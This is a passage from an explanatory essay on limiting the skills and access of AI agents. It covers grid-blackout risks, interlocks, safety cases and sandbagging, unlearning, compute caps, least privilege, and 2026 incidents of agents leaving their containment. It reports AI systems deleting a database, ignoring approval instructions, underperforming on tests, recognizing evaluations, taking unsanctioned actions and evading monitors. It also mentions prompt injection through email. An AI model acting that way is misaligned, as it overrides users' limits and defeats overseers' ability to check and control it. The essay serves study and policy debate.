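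Hurricane Maria provides some real-world evidence. It destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died in the following six months, or about 1 in 1,100. The same rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths. That would be a national catastrophe, but it's about a thousandth of the deaths implied by the 90 percent estimate.

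Neither number is a good forecast. The hurricane caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths directly, which makes the rate too high for a blackout alone. But Puerto Rico also received fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, and much less help would be available if the whole mainland lost power. Deaths would also rise faster over time, because hospitals, water systems and food warehouses can get through a few days on stored fuel and supplies but not several months.

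The most harm an agent could do by controlling a power grid depends heavily on how much equipment breaks and how long repairs take. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Large transformers can take years to replace. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on a federal analysis that found that losing just nine important substations on a hot day could black out the United States from coast to coast. Engineers might restart the grid within days if an agent only turned it off, but the blackout might last for many months in some areas if the agent could also destroy transformers.

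An accident is easier to recover from than an attack by an agent that still has access. A hostile agent could shut down each power station as repair crews got it running again, so they would first have to remove the agent or run the grid without the computers it could reach.

Even a permanent blackout would probably not cause human extinction. Roughly 700 million people already live without electricity, and many of them grow their own food. They would suffer if trade in fertilizer and medicine collapsed, but they would probably not all die. An AI that wanted to survive would also have a reason to keep the grid running, because its computers need power, but that wouldn't prevent an accidental blackout.

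### Limits that work whatever the agent wants

Engineers built protections against faulty controllers long before AI agents existed. Some of these protections work even when no one knows the controller's goals, but all of them have drawbacks.

A *mechanical interlock* is a physical part that prevents a dangerous action even if the software commands it. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the hardware interlocks used in an earlier model and relied on software to prevent overdoses. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Investigators found one of the same software errors in the earlier model, but there it had only blown fuses because the interlocks stopped the beam.

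Interlocks cost money and cause unnecessary shutdowns. Their designers also have to know in advance which actions are dangerous. On a power grid, disconnecting a line to protect it puts more load on the others. Protective equipment spread the 2003 blackout this way, although it also saved the generators. Interlocks can also fail because people leave them off. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had a physical key switch that should have blocked changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

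Rate limits restrict how much an agent can change in a given time. Emerald AI's software reduces data centers' power use when the grid is under strain, within limits that the utility and the data center agree on beforehand. The utility sets the maximum size, length and frequency of the cuts and the minimum notice, while the data center sets the minimum supply for its critical work. If one site's limits were 50 megawatts for two hours once a day, even badly misaligned software could cut that site's supply by at most 100 megawatt-hours a day, provided it couldn't change the limits.

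Limits on each agent aren't enough if many agents act together. If a hundred sites each cut their demand by 50 megawatts at the same moment, total demand would fall by 5,000 megawatts, but Europe's main grid keeps reserves for a sudden imbalance of only 3,000. Stewart and colleagues include synchronized responses among the operational risks of AI for this reason. A grid operator would therefore also need to limit the total change. These limits may prevent an agent from doing enough in a real emergency, even when it is right.

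Separate networks keep an agent away from the equipment. CISA recommends designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system but gives it no permanent way back in. The strictest version is a one-way link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back to the control network. The AI system can then predict that a generator will fail but can't prevent the failure, and the utility loses the benefit of fast automatic control. The separation also does little if an operator types in whatever the system recommends.

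Requiring a person's approval before an agent does something that cannot be undone is a weaker limit, because it depends on that person's judgment, but it would have helped PocketOS. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Australian-led guidance calls for human approval before resetting systems or deleting critical records. The software has to enforce the approval step, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first, as Lemkin's did. Approval also slows work down, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them.

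Manual fallback means people can run the service without the computers. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours. The hackers had ruined some of the control equipment, so the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months.

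A utility that depended more on automation might not have recovered as quickly. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and Stewart and colleagues worry that staff will no longer recognize a dangerous decision. A utility has to pay for trained staff and regular drills, and it has to keep switches that a person can operate, even where a fully automatic substation would be cheaper. Without those people and switches, it can't shut off a misbehaving agent without also cutting power to its customers.

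## Whether an AI can be kept, or shown to be, too unskilled to cause a catastrophe

Interlocks, trained crews and separate networks cost money for as long as an agent is running. A utility could do without some of them if it knew the agent lacked the skill to do serious harm. A model that can't plan a break-in is little threat to a locked network, whatever its goals and whoever gives it orders. Low skill doesn't prevent accidents, since even a crude alarm is dangerous if it is wired to a missile. But hacking, designing weapons and gaining resources all take great skill, so a model without it would be unlikely to get around the limits placed on it.

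A developer can try to build a model without the dangerous skills, or test a finished model to try to show that it lacks them. Until recently, developers relied mostly on testing.

### How an inability argument works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The method comes from older dangerous industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers update them from the start of a system's development until it is retired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. The claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this model cannot carry out that attack". The evidence might be test results, and the argument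 explains why the evidence supports the claim.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. An *inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting. A *control* argument is that it couldn't do so given the restrictions around it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that it could but wouldn't, and a *deference* argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Inability arguments therefore depend on the system's low skill, control arguments largely on its limited access, and trustworthiness arguments on how it behaves when it has the chance to do harm.

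An inability argument has six steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, list the ways in which the model or its users could cause that harm, and the skills each way requires.
3. Design a test for each skill, so that a model that fails the test could not do the real thing.
4. Show that the model fails even after training on the tests.
5. Show that this training brings out the model's full ability, that the model won't gain the skill while in use, and that real attackers won't find much better methods than the red team did.
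6. Conclude that the model cannot cause the harm.

Clymer and colleagues want the conclusion to hold even if the model is running on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that a developer can't rely only on the model's lack of access, because a highly autonomous system might gain affordances that nobody meant to give it. A sound inability argument would answer that worry by showing that the model lacks the skill to do harm even with them.

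Balesni and colleagues are concerned with *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They split the risk into three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme}).$$

Their *harm inability* argument is meant to show that the last factor is small. If the three factors are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.01, the risk is 0.18 percent, which is above the 0.1 percent limit that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. Halving the last factor would lower the risk to 0.09 percent. The factors are multiplied because scheming causes harm only if all three things happen. The result leaves out accidents and misuse, so it isn't the model's total risk.

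### A worked example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The argument divides the main claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. In a simplified version with invented results, a developer might want to show that its model could not black out a region for months.

| Skill the attack needs | Test | Successes in 50 tries | After extra training |
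|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a utility's office network | Enter a simulated company network | 31 | 38 |
| Reach the network that controls equipment | Cross between two simulated networks | 9 | 17 |
| Destroy equipment that takes months to replace | Damage a transformer in a simulated substation | 0 | 0 |

If the attack needs all three skills, the zeros in the last row are enough to support the claim that the model is too unskilled to carry it out, even though it is good at breaking into offices.

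But 50 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be worrying if many people used the model, because a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a *margin of safety* with easier versions of each test. For example, testers could give the model a complete diagram of the substation. If it still fails, it is probably far from having the skill, but if it succeeds, an attacker with a stolen diagram might succeed too.

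The red team may also have missed a way to cause the harm. An agent that can't destroy a transformer could still shut down power stations each time they are repaired, which would take only the skills in the first two rows. Balesni and colleagues point out that there is no agreed procedure for making sure that a list of ways to cause harm is complete.

A human accomplice could also supply the missing skill. An engineer who had worked in substations might know how to damage a transformer but not how to break into the network. The test results could then support the claim that the model cannot cause the blackout alone, but not that nobody could use it to cause one.

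### Why failed tests are weak evidence

Passing a test shows that a model has at least the skill the test requires. To show that a model is too unskilled to cause a catastrophe, a developer needs an upper limit on its skill, and failed tests provide one only if the testers drew out everything the model could do. Drawing out a model's abilities is called *elicitation*, and it is difficult because the methods keep improving. Better software around a model, known as scaffolding, can raise its scores months after release without any change to the model.

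A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The main proposal for preventing this is to train the model on excellent solutions to very similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to do badly on the test. Balesni and colleagues describe several ways this could go wrong. If the solutions came from another model that was sandbagging, they would teach poor performance. Even good solutions can lower a model's score by teaching it the wrong method. For example, a model might be best at solving physics problems by running simulations, but training on algebraic solutions would steer it toward algebra.

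Testers can also compare each model with the ones before it. If scores on dangerous skills have risen steadily with model size and a larger model then scores lower, testers should suspect that it is deliberately underperforming. This works only if skills grow smoothly, but some seem to appear abruptly.

AI systems also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model commented so often on being in an evaluation that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Apollo was studying the model's behavior rather than its skill, but a model that recognizes a test can also more easily hide what it can do.

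These problems are less serious in ordinary engineering. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers decide what an aircraft's control system should do before they build it, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. The safety case can also go out of date without the user knowing, since a company that builds a product on another firm's model may depend on updates it doesn't control. Seeing the supplier's safety case would help, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models don't currently make these cases available to customers.

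### Keeping dangerous skills out of a model

If it's hard to prove that a finished model lacks a skill, a developer could try to make sure the model never has it. Bostrom's stunting was a crude version of this, since it would make a system worse at everything. Current methods aim to remove particular skills and leave the rest.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat limiting an AI's dangerous skills as a goal separate from alignment. Alignment depends on context, because a request that is fine in a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by pretending to be students or teachers. The paper's proposed limits on the most dangerous skills would hold in every context, whatever reason the user gives. They would forbid detailed guidance on making a pathogen deadlier, for instance.

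Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by filtering its training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that removing text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning such skills later as applying safeguards after training did. But the filter has to catch nearly all the relevant text, and if it misses too much, the developer may have to retrain the model at great expense. The filter also has to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, which is difficult because vaccine research and weapons work draw on much of the same virology.

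After training, developers most often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Siddiqui and colleagues call this *suppression*, because the model still has the skill but has been taught not to use it. It differs from *removal*, after which no method could restore the skill. Suppression often fails. In a 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

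*Machine unlearning* is meant to make a trained model lose one kind of knowledge and keep the rest. So far, retraining can easily undo it. Stephen Casper and colleagues found in 2025 that the most resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps of retraining meant to restore the knowledge, a small fraction of the work of training a model from scratch. Retraining the model for a harmless purpose can also restore the knowledge by accident.

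Even if developers removed all the dangerous knowledge from a model that reasons well, it might be able to work that knowledge out again from facts it still has. Developers would find this hard to prevent without also removing the general reasoning that makes the model useful.

Siddiqui and colleagues accept that removal is imperfect but think it is worth making dangerous skills more expensive to recover. This would stop most attackers, who have limited money and expertise, even if it didn't stop a government that had stolen the model. That is a good reason to use these methods against ordinary crime, but it is less reassuring about a catastrophe, because a single attacker with enough money and patience could cause one.

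The problem is worst for *open-weight* models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and change, including to remove safeguards. By common benchmarks, these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, so a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model today may be available in an open-weight one within about a year. Filtering the training data is the most promising protection because developers can't supervise these models after release.

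Siddiqui and colleagues also count filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and rules about which tools it may use, as capability control. These measures limit access but leave the model's skill unchanged. Unlike changes to the model, some of them can give firm guarantees, as the payment software does by rejecting every invoice above $500. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining limits on data, training and tools.

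### Narrow systems and caps on computing

A developer could also build systems that are good at only one thing. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, researchers and officials distinguished autonomy, generality, and intelligence within a field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very intelligent in its field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent but not general, so it couldn't plan a coup. Systems that combine all three are the hardest to control.

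Many users don't need such a combination. People often ask AI systems to look up facts, summarize documents or suggest ideas, and a much less skilled model could do a lot of this work. But some harmful projects break down into steps that each look harmless, so an attacker might still make substantial progress with several weaker systems.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, wants limits that apply to every developer. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes an indefinite cap on the computing used to train any one neural network, and another on how fast the network can run. He thinks humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems below the caps. If some benefit required a more powerful system, people could decide together whether to build it, and do so slowly.

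Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ calculations to train and suggests that this may be near the boundary between systems that compete with humans and systems that surpass them. He notes that a human brain performs roughly as many calculations during an upbringing. By a very rough estimate, the brain performs up to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds.

A cap on computing is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on finding out what a model can do. An inspector would have to measure computing, which requires chips and electricity, but wouldn't need to know the model's goals or whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests.

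But developers can get more skill from the same amount of computing as training methods improve. If those improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of skill every year, then after five years a cap of 10²⁵ would allow models that would take 32 times as much computing to train today. Developers can also save computing by starting from an existing model, as Aguirre acknowledges. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold skill steady, and companies would probably resist each reduction.

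A cap on each network also doesn't limit the number of copies. In Karnofsky's argument about several hundred million AI workers, each one only has to be about as capable as a person. A government that adopted Aguirre's limits would still have to decide how many of the permitted systems could run at once, and for whom.

### Where the inability argument stands

Clymer and colleagues rated the inability argument strong for weak models but expected it to fail as AI became more powerful. They reasoned that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous skills, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough money to keep the copies running. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues likewise thought that early safety cases would rely on inability but that later ones would have to argue that dangerous skills wouldn't lead to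 unacceptable harm. They added that the alternative arguments lacked well-established methods and that nobody had yet tested them under real pressure.

For cyberattacks, that change has already happened. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous skills. On September 1, 2026, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI could no longer argue that its best model lacked the skill for a serious attack, so it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, which is a control argument that depends on those limits holding.

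Biology and chemistry are less clear. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports that the model has reached one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. By mid-2026, several developers had said that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

A developer may be unable to rule out a dangerous skill even if its model lacks it, because the tests are too easy or the results fall between a clear pass and a clear failure. Treating the model as dangerous is then a reasonable precaution, but it isn't evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. Developers also set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them, although they have a commercial interest in the answer.

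Testers are also running out of sufficiently hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. If a safety case depended on the model being unable to manage a month-long project, this result couldn't show whether the model was able to. METR could write longer tasks, but people would have to spend months on each one to find out how long it takes.

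Evidence of inability can also become outdated quickly. Until April 2026, a developer could have cited the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack as something no AI could finish, but then Claude Mythos Preview finished it. The case that an older model is too unskilled to cause a catastrophe might still be sound after such a result, but it would be little evidence about the next model.

### Harms that are still out of reach

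An inability argument that fails for one harm may still succeed for another. Each way of causing a catastrophe may require several skills, and the argument holds if the model lacks any one of them. A model that can break into a company might still be unable to design a new pathogen, run a chip factory, or keep a large conspiracy secret for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found growing evidence of skills that could help an AI escape human control, but judged that they were not yet sufficient. The report predates GPT-6 Astra, so its judgment needs checking against newer models.

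Laboratory work may also remain a barrier for longer than the written tests suggest. Researchers have found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at helping develop virology procedures, but the trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models in the lab. A developer that tested only knowledge would overestimate how much those models could help a beginner. But the trial doesn't support an inability argument when the user is a trained biologist, who may already have the practical skills.

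The most durable arguments that an AI lacks a dangerous skill are based on its design. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which cannot process audio, whatever the prompt, because its developers built and trained it to handle text. Similarly, a program that only predicts voltages can't persuade an engineer to hand over a password. A power company that uses such a program still has to worry about errors, but it doesn't have to test the program for deception whenever someone finds a better way to draw out hidden skills.

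Narrow AI systems remain useful where a mistake could do great harm, as long as they are kept separate from general ones. A program that designs proteins can't plan an attack or order materials. But if a general agent can run that program, testing either one alone would not show what they can do together.

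## Whether limits on access last

A developer that can no longer show that its model lacks dangerous skills has to rely on safeguards around the model. OpenAI did this when it gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. Such limits protect people only if someone deliberately decides what an agent can access, the agent cannot get around that decision, and people keep to it even when wider access would be profitable.

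### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues based their plan for preventing loss of control on access rather than skill. They think a plan based on skill would be ideal, but that nobody yet knows enough to write one. Experts disagree about which skills an AI would need to escape human control, such as whether it would have to be able to copy itself, and about what those skills consist of. Developers also set their thresholds differently. In 2025, Anthropic set one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind set one for a model that had substantially sped up AI development. Skills that are each below a threshold might also be dangerous together.

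Stix and colleagues therefore suggest that an organization start with the *deployment context*: what the system will do and where. An army might use one model to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both are used in a military environment, but only the targeting system's deployment context is high-stakes. Critical infrastructure and AI research can be high-stakes too, and Stix and colleagues think organizations should give up some uses there.

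The organization then removes any of the agent's affordances and permissions that the task doesn't need, works out what else the remaining ones would make possible, and narrows them. It also considers whether the agent could persuade someone to grant it more.

An organization can start limiting an agent's access today, because it can list the agent's accounts without settling what the agent is capable of. But some uncertainty remains about what the agent could do with that access. Stix and colleagues leave open which affordances and permissions are strictly necessary for various high-stakes uses, and nobody can list everything an agent might do with an email account. Removing an affordance, such as internet access, is more reliable than narrowing it, because removal also prevents misuses that nobody thought of.

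### One email agent, permission by permission

Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes and answers a person's email, and they assume it isn't deployed in a high-stakes context. The agent can use the internet, the calendar and all the files on the user's computer. It may read, send and delete email and download attachments.

| Proposed access | What could go wrong | Narrower version |
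|---|---|---|
| Internet | Many things that answering email never requires | None; the user supplies any information the agent needs |
| Deleting email | The user can't recover a message | The agent can only archive messages |
| All the user's files | The agent attaches a confidential file | One folder that only the user can add to |
| Sending email | The agent sends something it shouldn't | The user approves each message |
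| Reading the whole inbox | The agent reveals one person's messages to another | The agent sees only the current conversation |
| Calendar | The agent reveals a private appointment | The agent sees only which times are free |
| Downloading attachments | The computer gets infected | No downloads, or only small files of safer types |

Most of these limits make the agent less useful. If it sees only the current conversation, it won't notice that a client gave a different date last week. A user who has to approve every message also saves less time.

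The user also has to decide whether the agent may ask for more access. Letting it ask could be convenient, but some people would approve its requests without thinking. Stix and colleagues want the user to review all these choices when a more capable model replaces the old one, or when the inbox starts to receive more confidential messages.

The example deliberately leaves out attackers. Anyone can write to the agent, so an attacker could try to control it by hiding instructions in an email, which is called *prompt injection*. The narrower limits help here too, because a hijacked agent could reveal only one conversation and the contents of one folder, not everything on the computer. The same limits apply if the agent is misaligned or makes a mistake.

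### Least privilege for people and for agents

The rule behind this exercise is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial for engineers by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists it among the principles for designing secure systems and applies it to people as well as programs. An account that only makes backups, for instance, has no need to install software. The tutorial also describes a *prescript*, a rule that someone must follow before getting access. It gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary, as the user does when approving an email.

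Organizations have mostly followed a looser version of least privilege. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they gave permissions to roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An accountant can therefore open all the company's accounts all year, even if she needs only one today. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could work out what the task requires and issue only those permissions. The agent can't misuse a credential that the system never issued, so according to the paper, this protection should hold as agents become more capable.

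That is true of the withheld credential, but an agent may find a different one. PocketOS lost its database because an agent working in a test environment could use a credential with much broader permissions. Software that grants permissions may also misjudge what a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a manipulated request could lead such software to grant too much access.

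The same paper applies least privilege at five levels. For an agent that pays invoices, a company would decide:

- whether the agent can see the payment tool at all;
- whether the current step of the task calls for a payment;
- whom the agent can pay, and how much;
- how much of the supplier's record the tool sends back to the agent;
- how much of its authority the agent can pass to another agent.

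Even careful limits on each agent can fail when agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of a company's different agents may combine. Suppose one agent can read salary records but can't send email, while another can email outsiders but can't read the records. If the first can send messages to the second, together they can leak everyone's salary. A company that checked each agent separately would miss this risk.

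Current products are much cruder than these proposals. Phone apps have to declare which features they want to use, and the owner can refuse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends something similar for agents, so that a weather tool could not read private email. But it finds only limited controls of this kind in existing agent software. The agent system IronClaw, for example, has just four broad permissions for its tools.

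### The argument that society will become vulnerable

Stix and colleagues think limits on access can reduce the danger now and in the near future, but they doubt that the limits will last. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will become more skilled, including in ways that could help them escape control.
2. Wider access will bring larger profits and strategic advantages, so people will grant it. Some systems may also gain access by themselves.
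3. Eventually a system will have, or be able to get, enough skill and access to cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues call this a *state of vulnerability*.
4. Sooner or later, something will go wrong.

Stix and colleagues compare this state of vulnerability to sitting on a powder keg. Misalignment could set off a catastrophe, and so could a *pure malfunction*, in which a system fails for reasons unrelated to its goals. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about a certain very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would not remove such faults, and nobody can prove in advance that a system will never have one. Each new model, new use or widening of access also changes the risk, so Stix and colleagues regard every deployment in a state of vulnerability as a gamble.

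The last step is weaker than it looks, because most malfunctions would not cause a catastrophe even in a powerful system. The models that misread a rare string harmed nobody. The total risk also depends on whether the yearly risk stays constant. A constant yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about 63 percent over a century, but a risk that started at 1 percent and halved each year would never add up to more than about 2 percent. Disaster is therefore not inevitable even if the risk never reaches zero, and the outcome depends on whether people improve safeguards faster than new systems add danger.

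Stix and colleagues suggest that testing, monitoring and emergency plans might keep a vulnerable society safe indefinitely, though they think this would be difficult.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step toward a catastrophe needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step is not automatically evidence for the next. People who delegate a great deal to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. On their account, control could remain adequate even if AI's abilities grew faster than people's means of control, as long as control started with enough of a margin.

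Much therefore depends on whether people will really widen access, and whether agents will exceed it.

### How much access people grant

In many organizations, nobody decides in detail what an agent may do, because the agent uses access that was meant for somebody else. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) collects figures on how broad that access is. One vendor found that accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. Of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed.

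These figures describe people and ordinary software, and many of the extra permissions may be harmless. These permissions have lasted partly because their holders rarely use them. Agents may use such permissions more, since they often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

A programmer who connects an agent to GitHub with one common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. The agent can use them in every repository, or code project, that the programmer can open. If there are 50 repositories and the task is to fix a bug in one of them, the agent can also change the other 49. Programmers have a reason to grant this much access even without pressure from rival companies, because it is the quickest way to get started. Developers are also tempted to hand over many tools at once because an agent's flexibility makes it useful.

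Governments also have strategic reasons to give AI more access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that adopting AI weapons and carefully bringing AI into command systems is "increasingly essential for military strength". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, but this didn't keep AI out of the armed forces because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

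There is good evidence that people grant agents more access than their tasks require, but much less that they grant enough for an agent to cause a catastrophe. No government has publicly put an AI system in command of a whole military force, and grid operators still use AI mainly for advice.

### Agents outside their limits in 2026

Agents from several developers acted outside their authorized limits in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left the closed environments meant to contain them. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

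These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that an agent's resources stay close to the access people give it. At least for models that are very good at hacking, the access they were officially given was a poor guide to what they could reach. But we can't calculate how often agents exceed their limits, because nobody has published the number of runs in which they didn't. As far as is publicly known, the incidents did no damage on a national scale.

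These incidents show less about whether good limits are possible, because some of the limits were badly built. In September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, though its developers had meant to contain it. Developers can fix an error like this, but such fixes wouldn't stop an agent that could defeat any limit.

OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

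An outside review gives some reason for caution about that conclusion. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

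### When OpenAI took access away

OpenAI responded to these incidents by stopping some of its work several times in about ten weeks, so economic pressure had not made it impossible to withdraw access.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | OpenAI restored it with more monitoring and user control |
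| July, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately; much of the work with Astra was still paused in mid-August |
| By August 18 | Two weeks of one kind of training for models it planned to release | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
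| September 20 | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI resumed on October 1 and barred internet access |

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the background to the first of these pauses. Persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. Limited internal use revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI built new tests from those failures.

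The pauses are evidence that a company can reverse a decision about access, even while preparing to go public, as Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The September pause also had a lasting effect, because the models resumed work with less access than before.

However, that pause lasted only 11 days, and it seems to have affected mainly OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withdrawing a model already in use, because no hospital or utility depended on it. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would cut off a widely used agent for months despite customer complaints.

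### What withdrawal costs and who can order it

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from the work to secure the company's research. The new monitoring system alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as it monitors, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost OpenAI about another $20 million.

The cost of falling behind a rival may be larger. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. As an invented example, suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion if its rival also pauses, but $4 billion if the rival keeps going and takes its customers. A company that expects $2 billion of harm from continuing would pause only if it believed its rival would too.

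Commercial pressure can favor limits on access. In its policy newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI says that models people can trust make better products. But customers pay for protection against harm to themselves, such as an agent deleting their database, and much of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from the company.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants ways to coordinate pauses between companies and countries, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Coordination would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing, because rivals would pause too. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by industry can't stop governments from racing for military dominance. They expect states to deter one another by threatening cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centers, against any AI project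 that looks like a bid for dominance. Such a threat might restrain a government that would ignore an appeal to caution, but a mistaken attack on a data center could start a war.

OpenAI itself ordered all of its pauses. Under its August rules, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the system has probably detected a serious breach, staff from the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

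An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That delay may be short enough to stop an attack that takes days, but PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. The system also examines the model's written reasoning where it is available. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Pachocki has acknowledged this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

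A government can withdraw an AI system from its own offices, as President Trump did with Anthropic's models in February, but that doesn't mean it can stop a private company's research. If only the company that a pause would hurt can order one, the public depends on that company's judgment.

### Limits on how long an agent acts alone

A regulator could instead limit how much an agent does before a person checks it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues for this as an alternative to rules based on the computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But many agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computing done while in use, which a training threshold doesn't count.

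Osogami doesn't think capping this second kind of computing would work either, because it is hard to say where a run begins and ends. Agents can store the results of one run and use them in another, and some keep learning while they work. He proposes capping the number of actions instead. Developers can usually recognize a single harmful action and rule it out, and a few actions together are not much more dangerous. Nobody can be as confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has chosen them to work together.

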